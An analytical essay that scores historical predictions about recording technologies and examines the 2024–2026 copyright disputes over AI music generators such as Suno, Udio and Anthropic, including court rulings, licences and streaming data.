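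Valenti also underestimated VCR ownership. He cited a Japanese estimate that 30 to 35 million American homes would have a VCR by 1990, and warned that this would leave two-thirds of households without one. The actual share of households with a VCR by 1990 was about two-thirds.

Both supporters and opponents of regulating digital tape made dire forecasts. In the Congressional Record (1990), a New York senator warns that digital recording could "destroy our domestic music industry" if not properly managed. Congress imposed a levy in 1992 and the format failed with consumers, so the warning was never tested. A Los Angeles Times column, *A Call to Arms on Record Industry Home Taping 'Tax'* (1991), called the proposed levy "guaranteed to cripple innovation". Within a decade Americans were buying MP3 players, which the levy did not cover. If the levy contributed to digital tape's failure, however,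 the column was right about that format.

Electronics makers made a better forecast in 1985. They told a Senate subcommittee that portable stereos were increasing music sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Home Taping Industry Hits 'Royalty' Plan* (1985). The labels' own cassettes were already earning more than vinyl.

Similar optimism about Napster proved wrong. Some people thought free music online would "help, not hurt" sales, according to the introduction to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, but revenue fell steeply. At a Berkman Klein Center (2019) panel, a copyright teacher recalled asking students to find the theme from *The Simpsons* on Napster. They found it in about 20 seconds, which he remembered as "the end of the music industry". A memory from 20 years later is poor evidence of what anyone expected at the time, but pessimism was more accurate than optimism in this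 case.

### After Napster lost

In 2002 David Bowie told the New York Times that he was "fully confident" that copyright would no longer exist in ten years, but it survived. *David Bowie foretold the economic future of music* (Lebrecht, 2016) reprints the full passage, in which Bowie also doubted whether record labels would be worth signing to.

In the same interview Bowie predicted that music would become "like running water or electricity". He was right, and streaming arrived roughly when he expected. But he wrongly expected this change in how people listened to end payment for music.

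Steve Jobs made nearly the opposite mistake. In 2003, when Apple had just begun selling downloads, he told Rolling Stone that the subscription model for music was bankrupt. His forecast looked right for about a decade, but paid subscriptions now bring in more than half of the world's recorded-music revenue. He gave no date, so a forecaster would have scored him right in 2010 and wrong in 2020.

Critics of the labels also misjudged the licensed market. In a passage Techdirt quotes from the 2011–12 debate over SOPA, an anti-piracy bill, Joe Karaganis of the Social Science Research Council argued that the labels could not go on keeping 80% of the wholesale price of a download, and predicted that Apple's 30% retail cut would not last either. Major labels still take about 80% from new artists, and Spotify still takes about 30% of subscription revenue. His argument has held up only for artists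 who release their own music, who keep far more.

### The scores

| Stage | Who and when | Claim | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Edison, 1878 | Talking dolls for children | Christmas 1878 | On sale in 1890 | 12 years too early |
| Arrival | Edison, 1878 | Dictation as the main use | None | Music became the main use | Unscorable |
| Arrival | Sousa, 1906 | Amateur musicians disappear | None | They have not so far | Unscorable |
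| Arrival | Sousa, 1906 | Unpaid composers stop writing | If unpaid | Congress had them paid from 1909 | Unscorable |
| Arrival | London cable, 1928 | Two-thirds of British cinema musicians out of work | 1930 | About half in US theatres | Right direction, probably too gloomy |
| Arrival | London cable, 1928 | 50,000 US musicians out of work | "Shortly" | Cinemas employed about 22,000 | Too gloomy |
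| Legal fight | British labels, 1981 | Home taping is killing music | None | Revenue recovered | Unscorable |
| Legal fight | Valenti, 1982 | Studios devastated | If Congress did nothing | Tapes earned more than cinemas by 1986 | Too gloomy |
| Legal fight | Japanese estimate, 1982 | Recorders in 30 to 35 million US homes | 1990 | In about two-thirds of homes | Too low |
| Legal fight | Greenspan, 1985 | Labels decline further | If taping grew | The CD boom | Too gloomy |
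| Legal fight | New York senator, 1990 | Digital recording destroys the industry | If badly managed | Congress acted and the format failed | Unscorable |
| Legal fight | Columnist, 1991 | A levy cripples innovation | None | MP3 players escaped it | Unscorable |
| Legal fight | Napster optimists, about 2000 | Free music helps sales | If it spread | Real revenue down 31% by 2005 | Too hopeful |
| After the ruling | Bowie, 2002 | Copyright vanishes | 2012 | It survived | Too extreme |
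| After the ruling | Bowie, 2002 | Music on tap, like water | About 2012 | Spotify | Right |
| After the ruling | Jobs, 2003 | Subscriptions fail | None | Over half of revenue in 2025 | Unscorable |
| Licensed market | Karaganis, about 2012 | The labels' and Apple's cuts can't last | None | Similar cuts persist | Unscorable |

Nine of the 17 forecasts can be scored. One was right, and one got the direction right but the size wrong. Three others overstated the harm to musicians or companies, and one understated it. The forecasts were famous or easy to find, so these counts don't measure how often people in general are wrong.

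None of the forecasts of total collapse came true, but forecasts of losses within one trade or format were more accurate. The cinema musicians' warning was roughly right, and the labels were right to expect a large loss from file sharing, though they survived it. A forecaster who hears such a warning might expect a smaller loss than it predicts, and should ask which group it covers, since a forecast that is too gloomy for an industry may be accurate for one occupation in it.

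Few people predicted which business model would win, even though some of the winning models were already in use. Prerecorded videotapes were on sale when Valenti testified, and Rhapsody was selling subscriptions before Jobs dismissed the idea. People failed to see that a small or disappointing business would grow once the equipment was cheap and common.

The errors also tend to match the forecaster's interests. Edison was promoting a phonograph, Jobs was selling downloads, and Valenti and Greenspan were arguing for levies that would pay the industries they spoke for. Bowie is an exception, since an artist with a valuable catalogue had nothing to gain from the end of copyright. (He had sold bonds backed by his royalties a few years earlier, so he may have thought about it more than most.)

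### Is the sky ever falling?

*Is the Sky Falling on the Content Industries?* (Lemley, 2011) reviews how copyright owners reacted to the gramophone, radio, cable television, the photocopier, the video recorder, cassettes, MP3 players and Napster, among others. Each time the owners predicted ruin, and each time their industry survived. Lemley, a law professor, allowed that the owners might be right in 2011, but argued that they had lost the right to be believed.

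In a draft abstract, Lemley (2010) wrote of earlier predictions of extinction that "None have come to pass." He is right that such predictions have a terrible record, but his argument is a weaker guide to how large the losses from a new technology will be. In the published essay, he is more careful and concedes that each technology caused some revenue streams to decline while opening new ones. The new revenue often went to different people from those who had depended on the old streams.

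Some of his evidence is also too optimistic. He describes American consumers in the 1920s as perfectly happy to buy records they could hear free on the radio, but record sales fell steeply in the first half of that decade. Copyhype (2010), a blog that defends copyright, made a similar objection within weeks of the draft, citing Liebowitz's finding that sales took nearly 25 years to recover from radio. That overstates the harm from radio, because the Depression caused most of the decline.

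Lemley also reports that by 2008 Americans were making more legal music purchases than ever before, 70% of them downloads. Because a 99-cent song and a whole album each count as one purchase, the number of purchases could reach a record while revenue fell steeply.

A harder problem is that many warnings were conditional. If a copyright owner predicted ruin without payment and was then paid, the owner's survival doesn't prove the prediction wrong. Lemley himself notes that copyright law eventually covered many of these technologies, often through a compulsory or collective licence.

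Cases where owners asked for protection and got nothing useful are a better test, and they mostly support Lemley. The labels never got a levy on cassettes, the studios never got one on video recorders, and AM and FM stations still play records without paying the labels. Both industries survived. Napster fits this pattern less neatly, because the labels won in court and still lost most of their revenue. With so few cases, a forecaster can say only that legal protection has been a poor predictor of whether an industry would shrink.

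Copyhype also argues that Lemley treats very different industries as one, so that photography's effect on painters counts as evidence about television. It adds that copyright's critics raise false alarms too, predicting censorship or jails full of children every time Congress considers a stricter law. The 1991 column on the digital tape levy is a mild example. Copyhype is less convincing when it denies that anyone seriously claims music will stop without copyright, because Sousa came close to saying so in 1906, in a passage Lemley quotes.

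### Which forecasts survive

Lists of old predictions favor failures because people collect them for amusement, and a warning that came true isn't funny. Suppose that half of all warnings fail, and that writers are four times as likely to quote a failure as a success. Then 80% of the quoted warnings will be failures, and readers who trust the lists will think warnings are much less reliable than they are. Nobody knows the real ratio. But the London cable of 1928 was more accurate than Valenti's testimony, and nearly all the usual lists include the testimony while none include the cable, which survives in a newspaper archive.

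Predictions also change as people repeat them. *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph* gives a numbered list with the reproduction of music in fourth place. The 1878 article contains no such list, and the ranking makes Edison look more dismissive of music than he was. The Waipawa Mail's *Talking Films* (1928) carried the London cable on the same day as the Auckland Star but left out the word "cinema". This turned a forecast about cinema musicians into a forecast that two-thirds of all British musicians would lose their work, which anyone scoring it would judge wildly exaggerated.

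David Bowie predicted in 2002 that copyright would no longer exist by 2012, but his reputation as a forecaster has benefited from selective or lenient scoring. A 2009 headline on his own website, *Bowie Predicted Spotify And The Like Seven Years Ago*, leaves out the copyright claim. The Next Web (2012) checked that claim in the year it fell due and judged him "not far off", even though copyright was still in force. It would be fairer to score every dated claim from one source, such as a congressional hearing.

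## Where does the dispute over AI music stand?

In June 2024 the three major label groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, the two best-known makers of generative music systems. The labels began licensing the systems in October 2025, less than two years after they reached the general public between late 2023 and April 2024. That is about as quick as in the internet disputes. But by December 2026 no American court had decided whether a company may train a music generator on recordings without permission. The dispute is still unresolved, so it is a censored case with a minimum duration of about two and a half years.

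### The labels against Suno and Udio

Warner has settled with both companies and Sony with neither.

| Label group | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing, with a second suit since September 2026 | Settled and licensed, October 2025 |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 |
| Sony | Suing, with a second suit since September 2026 | Suing, with a second suit since July 2026 |

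Suno and the record labels barely dispute the main facts of their case. PayAuthors, a site that summarises court filings, reports in *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) that Suno admitted training its models on millions of recordings and taking audio from YouTube with a downloading program called YT-DLP. Suno argues that this was fair use. It also pleads copyright misuse, claiming that the labels have used their copyrights to suppress competition. Radio stations made a similar complaint about ASCAP in the 1930s.

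The fair use argument will probably depend on how the judge defines harm to the market. A pirated copy harms a song's market by replacing the song, but most of Suno's output doesn't replace any particular song. The labels therefore also rely on a theory called market dilution, under which a flood of new tracks harms the songs used in training by competing with all of them. The labels have a strong case if the judge accepts this theory, but if only replacement counts, they have to find outputs that closely resemble their recordings.

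In August 2026, the labels added a claim that could survive a fair use ruling. Section 1201 of the copyright statute separately forbids breaking a technical lock on copyrighted works, and the labels say Suno did this by bypassing YouTube's "rolling cipher", which is meant to prevent video downloads. The judge in the Suno case found their allegations sufficient, and Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) describes another court adopting his reasoning. A New York judge let a similar claim against Udio go ahead in April. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so none of these rulings establishes that YouTube's cipher counts as a lock.

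The deadline for summary judgment motions, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial, keeps moving:

| When the timetable was reported | Deadline for motions |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
| December 2025 | 14 August 2026 |
| March 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| October 2026 | 22 June 2027 |

The first three dates come from posts on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, from *Judge Saylor IV issues scheduling order in UMG Recordings v. Suno* (2025) to *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026). The last comes from PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The deadline was ten months away in January 2025 and still almost eight months away 21 months later. Any fair use ruling would come after the deadline, and the losing side would probably appeal.

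### A second suit over 60,202 recordings

The first Suno suit covers only 560 recordings, because the labels did not know what Suno had trained on when they filed it. They then gained access to the training data and asked to add 61,026 works. Judge Dennis Saylor refused in August 2026 and suggested a separate case. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Suno has asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first.

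US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top figure reserved for wilful infringement. That puts potential damages at $420,000 to $84 million in the first suit and about $45 million to $9 billion in the second.

Under Wu's condition, the two sides settle only if their expected awards differ by less than the legal costs they would save. If both assume the maximum award and their estimates of the labels' chances of winning differ by ten percentage points, the gap is $8.4 million in the first suit and about $900 million in the second. By this measure, the second suit makes a settlement harder. But Suno could not pay $9 billion, since investors valued the whole company at about $5.4 billion in 2026, according to Loudest's *Suno Urges Court To Block UMG And Sony's Bid*. A start-up that could be bankrupted also has a reason to pay more than its expected loss to settle.

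Talks between Suno and the two remaining labels had stalled by April 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026) cites a trade press headline that attributes the impasse with Universal to fees and equity. This is thin evidence, but a demand for equity would be consistent with the labels' past behavior, since they took shares in Spotify when they licensed their music to it.

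In September 2026, Suno replaced its models with a new set, v6. It says it trained v6 from scratch, using licensed music and data on which of two versions of a song users preferred, with nothing from Universal or Sony. If that is true, the first suit is now mostly about payment for past copying. But Sony and Universal allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

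Smaller rights owners are suing too. AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, a news aggregator, counted nine music copyright cases against Suno in late November 2026, five of them in California. They include suits by the owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music, which Chen (2026) reported that month in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*. The publisher Round Hill has said its damages could reach $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle.

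Another publisher, Reservoir, sued in October over 1,050 songs and asked for up to $186 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026) reports that Reservoir cites Suno's own licences against it, arguing that Warner and others can sell permission to train, so a market for that permission exists and copying without paying harms it. The argument is a little circular, because Suno signed its deal with Warner to end a lawsuit, and a company may pay to avoid a risk without owing anything. If judges accept the argument, each settlement will weaken the fair use defence against rights holders who haven't settled.

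### The publishers against Anthropic

Publishers are fighting a parallel dispute over lyrics with Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In the oldest case, which covers 499 songs, the publishers, including Universal's, asked in March 2026 for a ruling that neither the training nor Claude's output of lyrics was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic replied that training on lyrics is fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear.

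Judge Eumi Lee, who heard the arguments in October, seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence on the 21st and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A forecaster who treated her questions as a signal, as forecasters often do, would have changed direction within two weeks.

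The same publishers also tried to add claims that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to obtain copyrighted works. After the judge refused in October 2025, they brought a second suit, which they valued at $3 billion. In November 2026 a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

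Judges have refused to expand the first case against each of Suno, Udio and Anthropic, and in all three disputes the copyright owners have filed a second. The refusals keep the first cases small enough to decide, but claims over thousands of other works have to wait.

Sony's publishing business, Warner Chappell, BMG, Reservoir and Round Hill have also sued Anthropic. BMG has licensed Suno while suing Anthropic, so how a music owner treats one AI company is a poor guide to how it will treat another. Judge Lee is handling both the first fair use motions and Anthropic's motion to dismiss part of BMG's case, and will hear the motion to dismiss in February 2027.

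A ruling on lyrics would not settle the labels' cases, because lyrics belong to the composition and the labels are suing over recordings. Even if Anthropic wins on market harm, Suno could still lose, because people use Claude for many things besides lyrics, whereas a track made with Suno competes with other recordings for the same listeners.

### How far does the Ross ruling reach?

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use did so on 29 September 2026, in a case about legal research. Ross Intelligence was a start-up that built a search engine for court opinions. It worked like this:

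1. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and several passages from court opinions, rated by how well they answered it.
2. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Westlaw, a research service that Thomson Reuters owns.
3. Ross trained its system on the memos.
4. When a customer asked a question, the system returned passages from the opinions, which are not copyrighted. It did not show the headnotes.

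In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit held that Ross's use of Thomson Reuters's material was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross used the material for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

The ruling helps the labels because Ross lost even though its customers never saw the copied text, so a developer cannot rely on the argument that its training copies stay hidden. The labels can also argue that Suno's purpose is at least as close to theirs as Ross's was to Thomson Reuters's, because people listen to Suno's tracks just as they listen to records. The labels' and publishers' trade associations had filed a joint brief against Ross for this reason.

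But the court also noted that Ross's system was not generative and created no new expression. Suno will argue that its own system does create new expression, which usually favours fair use. The ruling also does not bind the judges in the main music cases, because the Third Circuit covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, while those cases are in Massachusetts, New York, California and Illinois. Two California judges sided with AI developers on training in 2025, in disputes over books, though one did so mainly because the plaintiffs had argued their case badly, according to Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*.

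Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection is serious for one-sentence summaries of the law, but it matters much less for songs, whose originality is not in doubt.

The case also shows that a win can be worth little to either side. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021 because of the cost of the litigation. The appeal ruling came five years later, when Ross was no longer a competitor.

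### The German rulings and other countries

GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and publishers, has won twice in the Munich Regional Court. In November 2025 the court ruled against OpenAI, whose chatbot had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court held that a model contains a copy of any lyrics it has memorised, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining does not cover such copies. That exception was the natural defence for OpenAI because Germany has no general fair use doctrine.

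GEMA's second win, on 31 July 2026, was against Suno. Green (2026), in *Humans 1, AI 0*, called it a landmark, but both of GEMA's wins came from a court of first instance. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, reported that Suno disagreed with the judgment and was considering an appeal. In five of the older American disputes, the side that won first later lost.

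The Danish society Koda sued Suno in November 2025, and Canada's SOCAN followed in September 2026. These cases could end years apart and with different answers, as cases over user uploads did.

### What the licences say

The main licences and licence offers for training on music are these:

| Licence | Date | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA's offer to AI companies | September 2024 | 30% of the developer's net income, with a minimum payment |
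| STIM, the Swedish collecting society | September 2025 | Fees plus a share of revenue, with software to trace which songs contributed |
| Universal and Udio | October 2025 | Price undisclosed; users' tracks stay on Udio's platform |
| Warner and Udio | November 2025 | Price undisclosed; a licensed service planned for 2026 |
| Warner and Suno | November 2025 | Price undisclosed; Suno to launch licensed models in 2026 |
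| BMG and Believe with Suno | 2026 | Price undisclosed |

The only precise price in the table is GEMA's asking rate of 30% of revenue, about twice the share that streaming services pay for compositions. If the labels also asked for twice their streaming share, their claim alone would exceed 100% of revenue, so the two claims can't both succeed. The actual rates are in the private deals.

STIM's licence relies on tracing an AI track back to the songs that influenced it. STIM's software may be better than the noisy methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, but STIM's members have reason to ask for evidence before they accept a payment based on it.

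The labels' deals focus on where AI-generated tracks can go. After its settlement with Universal, Udio stopped users from downloading their tracks. Suno has capped monthly downloads for subscribers and promised watermarks and fingerprinting, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). A track that stays inside the app can't take plays on Spotify, so these limits protect the labels' main source of income. They resemble the copy protection the labels demanded from Apple in 2003, which lasted about six years.

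Government bodies in India and the United States favour different approaches to licensing works for AI training. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a statutory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to, without giving owners the right to refuse. A central body would collect royalties at a rate set by the government once a developer began earning money. The U.S. Copyright Office, in a May 2025 report, preferred to let voluntary licensing develop and to consider collective licences only where the market failed.

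Voluntary licensing has worked quickly for large rights owners with lawsuits to settle. It is less promising for a songwriter with 50 songs, because AI developers have little reason to negotiate with someone who owns so few. The European collecting societies STIM and GEMA can negotiate for their members, but American societies mostly license performances, not the copying involved in AI training.

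### Who is getting paid?

Suno's reported annual revenue of $300 million is about 1% of what the world's record labels earned in 2025. Its valuation is about 18 times that revenue, so investors are paying for expected growth. The share of Suno's revenue that goes to Warner, BMG and Believe is not public.

In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union that banned recording in 1942, sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The claims are undecided, but they fit the pattern of earlier technologies, where labels made the deals and performers argued about their share afterwards. That argument took years after the Spotify share sales, whereas here it began within eight months of the first settlement.

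Performers are also trying a route that doesn't depend on the labels. The singer Jason Isbell and three others brought a proposed class action against Suno around the start of September. It relies on state laws that protect a person's name, likeness and voice, and on an Illinois law about biometric data such as voiceprints, and makes no copyright claims. Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that the Chicks and 15 others joined in November. The musicians argue that a label's licence for a recording doesn't include the singer's identity, and that Suno's v6 still accepts their names as prompts. Suno replies that its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical traits.

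The musicians filed a new complaint the day before the judge ruled on Suno's motion to dismiss. The judge denied the motion in light of that complaint, so Suno can probably file another. Houghton reads too much into the denial by treating it as a sign that the case is strong.

If the musicians win, a developer would need permission from the performer as well as the label and the publisher. Performers could then refuse permission, which they have rarely been able to do before. Developers would also have to negotiate with many more rights owners, and in the past that has pushed licensing towards collecting societies or statutes.

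### Are people listening to AI music?

Deezer, a French streaming service, runs software that detects fully AI-generated tracks. Its counts appear in Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026):

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of new uploads | Implied other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | More than 34% | About 97,000 |
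| July 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Just over half | Just under 90,000 |

AI uploads rose by about 80% in eight months. The last column is calculated from rounded figures, so its small fall may not be real. The column still suggests that most AI tracks added to human music rather than replacing it. Deezer's software may also miss some AI tracks, and a song that a person wrote and partly produced with AI would count as human.

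In April 2026, AI tracks made up 44% of uploads, but Deezer said they accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams and that about 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters use software to play a track over and over and collect royalties. Fake plays that go undetected take money from other artists, though Deezer says it pays nothing for the ones it finds.

Excluding fraudulent plays, AI music accounted for roughly 0.15 to 0.45% of listening on Deezer. An artist who would otherwise have earned $1,000 in royalties there would have lost $1.50 to $4.50 to genuine plays of AI music. If Deezer had caught none of the fraud, the loss would have been $10 to $30. Deezer is a fairly small service, and others may be worse at catching fraud. Spotify has removed 75 million spam tracks, according to *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (Stenlund, 2026), though spam includes more than AI music.

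This gap matters in court because Deezer's listening figure is much better evidence of harm than its upload figure. Universal and Sony cite the upload figure in their second complaint against Suno, where it sounds like strong evidence of market dilution. The listening figure is still small, but it may not stay that way, since it has risen from Deezer's estimate of about 0.5% of streams six months earlier.

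None of these figures measures what musicians earn, and neither does total revenue, which can grow while one group of musicians loses work. Early losses are most likely in background music for advertising, videos and games, where a client can commission a track from a composer or generate one for a few dollars. That work mostly doesn't pass through streaming services, so Deezer's counts would largely miss the loss.

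## How far does the comparison carry to generative AI?

The AI music dispute has so far followed a familiar course. Start-ups launched without licences, the labels sued them, and some labels sold them licences before any court had ruled on training. But past disputes that began this way ended very differently from one another, so it matters which earlier technologies AI most resembles.

### What AI shares with earlier technologies

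Peters calls the common sequence a "playbook". A company with a new technology either gets a licence first or launches without one and asks forgiveness. Rights owners then threaten or sue, and the two sides negotiate. Music executives saw AI in these terms early on. The Economist's *A battle royal is brewing over copyright and AI* (2023) quotes Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, warning AI companies not to "deploy in the market and beg for forgiveness", which he called the Napster approach. Suno and Udio took that approach within about a year.

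Many of the rights owners are the same companies as in past disruptions, and some are behaving as they did then. Warner, then the fourth largest of five major labels, gave Apple its first licence for the iTunes store, for a limited trial. It was also the first major label to license YouTube, in 2006, and Suno, in 2025, although Universal was the first to license Udio.

The legal question also has a close precedent. Courts once had to decide whether a piano roll was a copy of a song, and now they have to decide whether a trained model contains copies of the songs it learned from. Lind and Holz argue that the struggle over player pianos and phonographs is a reason for Congress and the courts to act early on AI. Their parallel works well for the copying involved in training but less well for the output, because a piano roll played the song its maker had copied, while most Suno tracks don't reproduce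 a song from the training data.

Peters is optimistic because copyright gives owners a say in negotiations, and because almost everyone loves music, so there is always money to be made by resolving a dispute. I find the second reason much weaker for AI. Napster, Apple and Spotify all needed recordings that people already loved. If listeners come to like generated tracks just as much, their love of music won't guarantee the existing owners anything.

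### What is new

*Say No to Suno*, a post on the musicians' rights blog The Trichordist, argues that earlier technologies reproduced and distributed music, whereas systems like Suno plunder it and undermine the market for artists. Its description of earlier technologies fits most of the reference class, but it overlooks sampling, which made new recordings out of old ones, and sound film, which put live musicians out of work.

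Another difference is that nobody can easily see which songs a model has used. Vázquez (2025), in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?*, accepts the Napster parallel but points out that songs on Napster were still distinguishable, while training makes them invisible. But Congress created a levy on digital recorders in 1992 and divided it among groups of owners in fixed shares, though nobody knew which songs each buyer had taped. So invisible training makes it hard to divide the money fairly, but it need not prevent owners from collecting any. Vázquez suggests that collecting societies could negotiate with AI companies for their members.

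File sharing made it almost free to copy songs that somebody had paid to record, but generative AI also makes it almost free to create new ones. According to an investor presentation cited in the *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026), Suno generates every two weeks as much music as Spotify's whole catalogue. Few of those tracks can find an audience, because people have limited time to listen.

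Finally, some AI companies are far richer than Napster, which settled for $26 million (Gendron, *A Matter of Self-Regulation*). Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion (Music Business Journal, 2025). That is about 30 times Napster's settlement after inflation, but only 0.4% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. Suno is much smaller than Anthropic.

Music disputes have involved rich defendants before, however. Sony, YouTube (which Google bought in 2006) and Cox all won their main cases, while Napster, MP3.com, Grokster and LimeWire lost theirs. Money let Sony and Cox keep appealing until they won, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the losing services depended more plainly on copying.

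### Does AI dwarf earlier threats?

In March 2026 the RIAA, the music publishers' association NMPA and six other groups filed a brief supporting the publishers who are suing Anthropic. In it, they called AI's ability to produce substitutes "unprecedented" and said that AI tracks "may soon dwarf" the number that people make. The second claim is about the number of tracks, not the size of the threat, and it is on its way to coming true. Apple Music reported that a third of its new music was entirely AI-generated (Kreps 2026, *Record Industry Proposes Adding Labels to AI-Generated Music*), and the share on Deezer is higher.

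The brief cites a study by CISAC, the international federation of collecting societies, which estimated that AI might cut creators' revenue by 24% in two years. That would be faster than the slump after Napster, when real US recorded-music revenue took six years to fall 31%. CISAC is an interested party, but its forecast is specific enough to check in 2028. Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA, was more measured. He told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that AI combines the threat of file sharing with the opportunity of streaming, and that its abuse could be as big a threat as file sharing was.

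The labels have sounded calmer still when talking to investors. Wieduwilt reports in *UMG told investors AI music is "not a material issue"* that a Universal executive put AI music at less than 0.5% of organic consumption. Musicologize's *Record Business Dilution Theory* contrasts this with Universal's claim in court that AI music will "substantially dilute the royalty pools". Both statements can be true if the harm is still to come, but the court claim would then be a forecast that measured losses don't yet support.

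EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replies that copyright owners have always panicked, and that the disasters they predicted from the player piano, the camera and the video recorder never happened. This is true of the video recorder, but Sousa's warning never had a fair test, and the list omits the cinema musicians of 1928, whose warning was roughly correct. Duke University adds that the camera is a limited analogy because it reproduces the world as it is, while AI can imitate human expression in almost any medium.

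EFF's stronger argument is that copyright punishes infringement, not competition. Two California judges disagreed about this in 2025. Judge Alsup compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to many competing works. Judge Chhabria thought no other use had "anything near the potential to flood the market". If Alsup's comparison is right, AI companies are more like cheaper competitors, who normally owe incumbents nothing, and a history of copying machines is the wrong reference class.

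Record labels cite past disruptions when doing so helps their case. In 2024 the RIAA and others likened Anthropic's defence to those of Napster and Grokster, according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Backs AI Copyright Lawsuit Against Anthropic, Sees Similarities with Napster*. Defendants can use an old defence for a new kind of harm, so forecasters should make their own comparison instead of borrowing one from either side.

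### Which past cases are most similar?

One way to compare is to rate each technology on four features, using 0 for no, ½ for partly and 1 for yes:

- It replaces performers.
- It copies existing songs or recordings without permission.
- It needs the industry's catalogue to work.
- It has a rich backer.

AI music scores 1 on every feature except the catalogue, where it scores ½. AI music models need a lot of music for training, but Suno says it didn't train its latest models on any music from Universal or Sony.

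The similarity score is 1 minus the weighted average difference from AI:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_k w_k\,|x_k - a_k|}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the past technology's rating on feature $k$, $a_k$ is AI's rating, and $w_k$ is the feature's weight. A score of 1 would mean identical ratings. Sound film is not one of the eight copyright disputes, but the table includes it because it is the best-documented case of a technology replacing musicians.

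| Technology | Replaces performers | Copies works | Needs catalogue | Rich backer | Score, equal weights | Score, performers count triple | Score, copying counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player piano | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Records | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Radio | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Home taping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
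| Sampling | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| File sharing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Streaming | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| User uploads | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Sound film | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Streaming, for example, differs from AI by 1 on performers and by ½ on each of the other features. If performers count triple, the weighted difference is 4.5 out of a possible 6, so streaming's score is 1 − 4.5/6 = 0.25.

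A forecaster who wants to know about musicians' jobs should give the first feature more weight. A simple count gives each of the nine cases 11% of the total weight. Weighting the cases by their scores in the "performers count triple" column instead raises sampling and sound film to 17% each and lowers streaming to 6%. The three internet cases together fall from 33% to 20%. For a question about copyright law, copying should count more, which moves sound film towards the bottom and puts the player piano, records, home taping and user uploads in a tie for second behind sampling.

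These ratings are my judgement, and other people would choose differently. Changing one rating by half a point moves an equal-weight score by about 0.13, so small gaps between scores aren't meaningful. Sampling ranks first or joint first under all three weightings, but someone who thinks samplers replaced no performers would lower its score from 0.75 to 0.50 in the weighting that counts performers triple.

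The most similar cases also have some of the poorest evidence. The law on sampling is still unsettled after more than 35 years, and sampling licence fees are private. Sound film has excellent data on jobs but offers almost no evidence on copyright. Streaming has the best financial data, but it resembles AI less than almost any other case.

### Will a newer technology end the dispute?

Several earlier disputes faded when the industry's revenue moved to something newer, but Rosenblatt and Singer doubt that this will happen soon with AI. They argue that the internet was so disruptive that improving on its first music services took a long time. If AI is the most disruptive technology since the internet, the technology that follows it "may be well off into the future".

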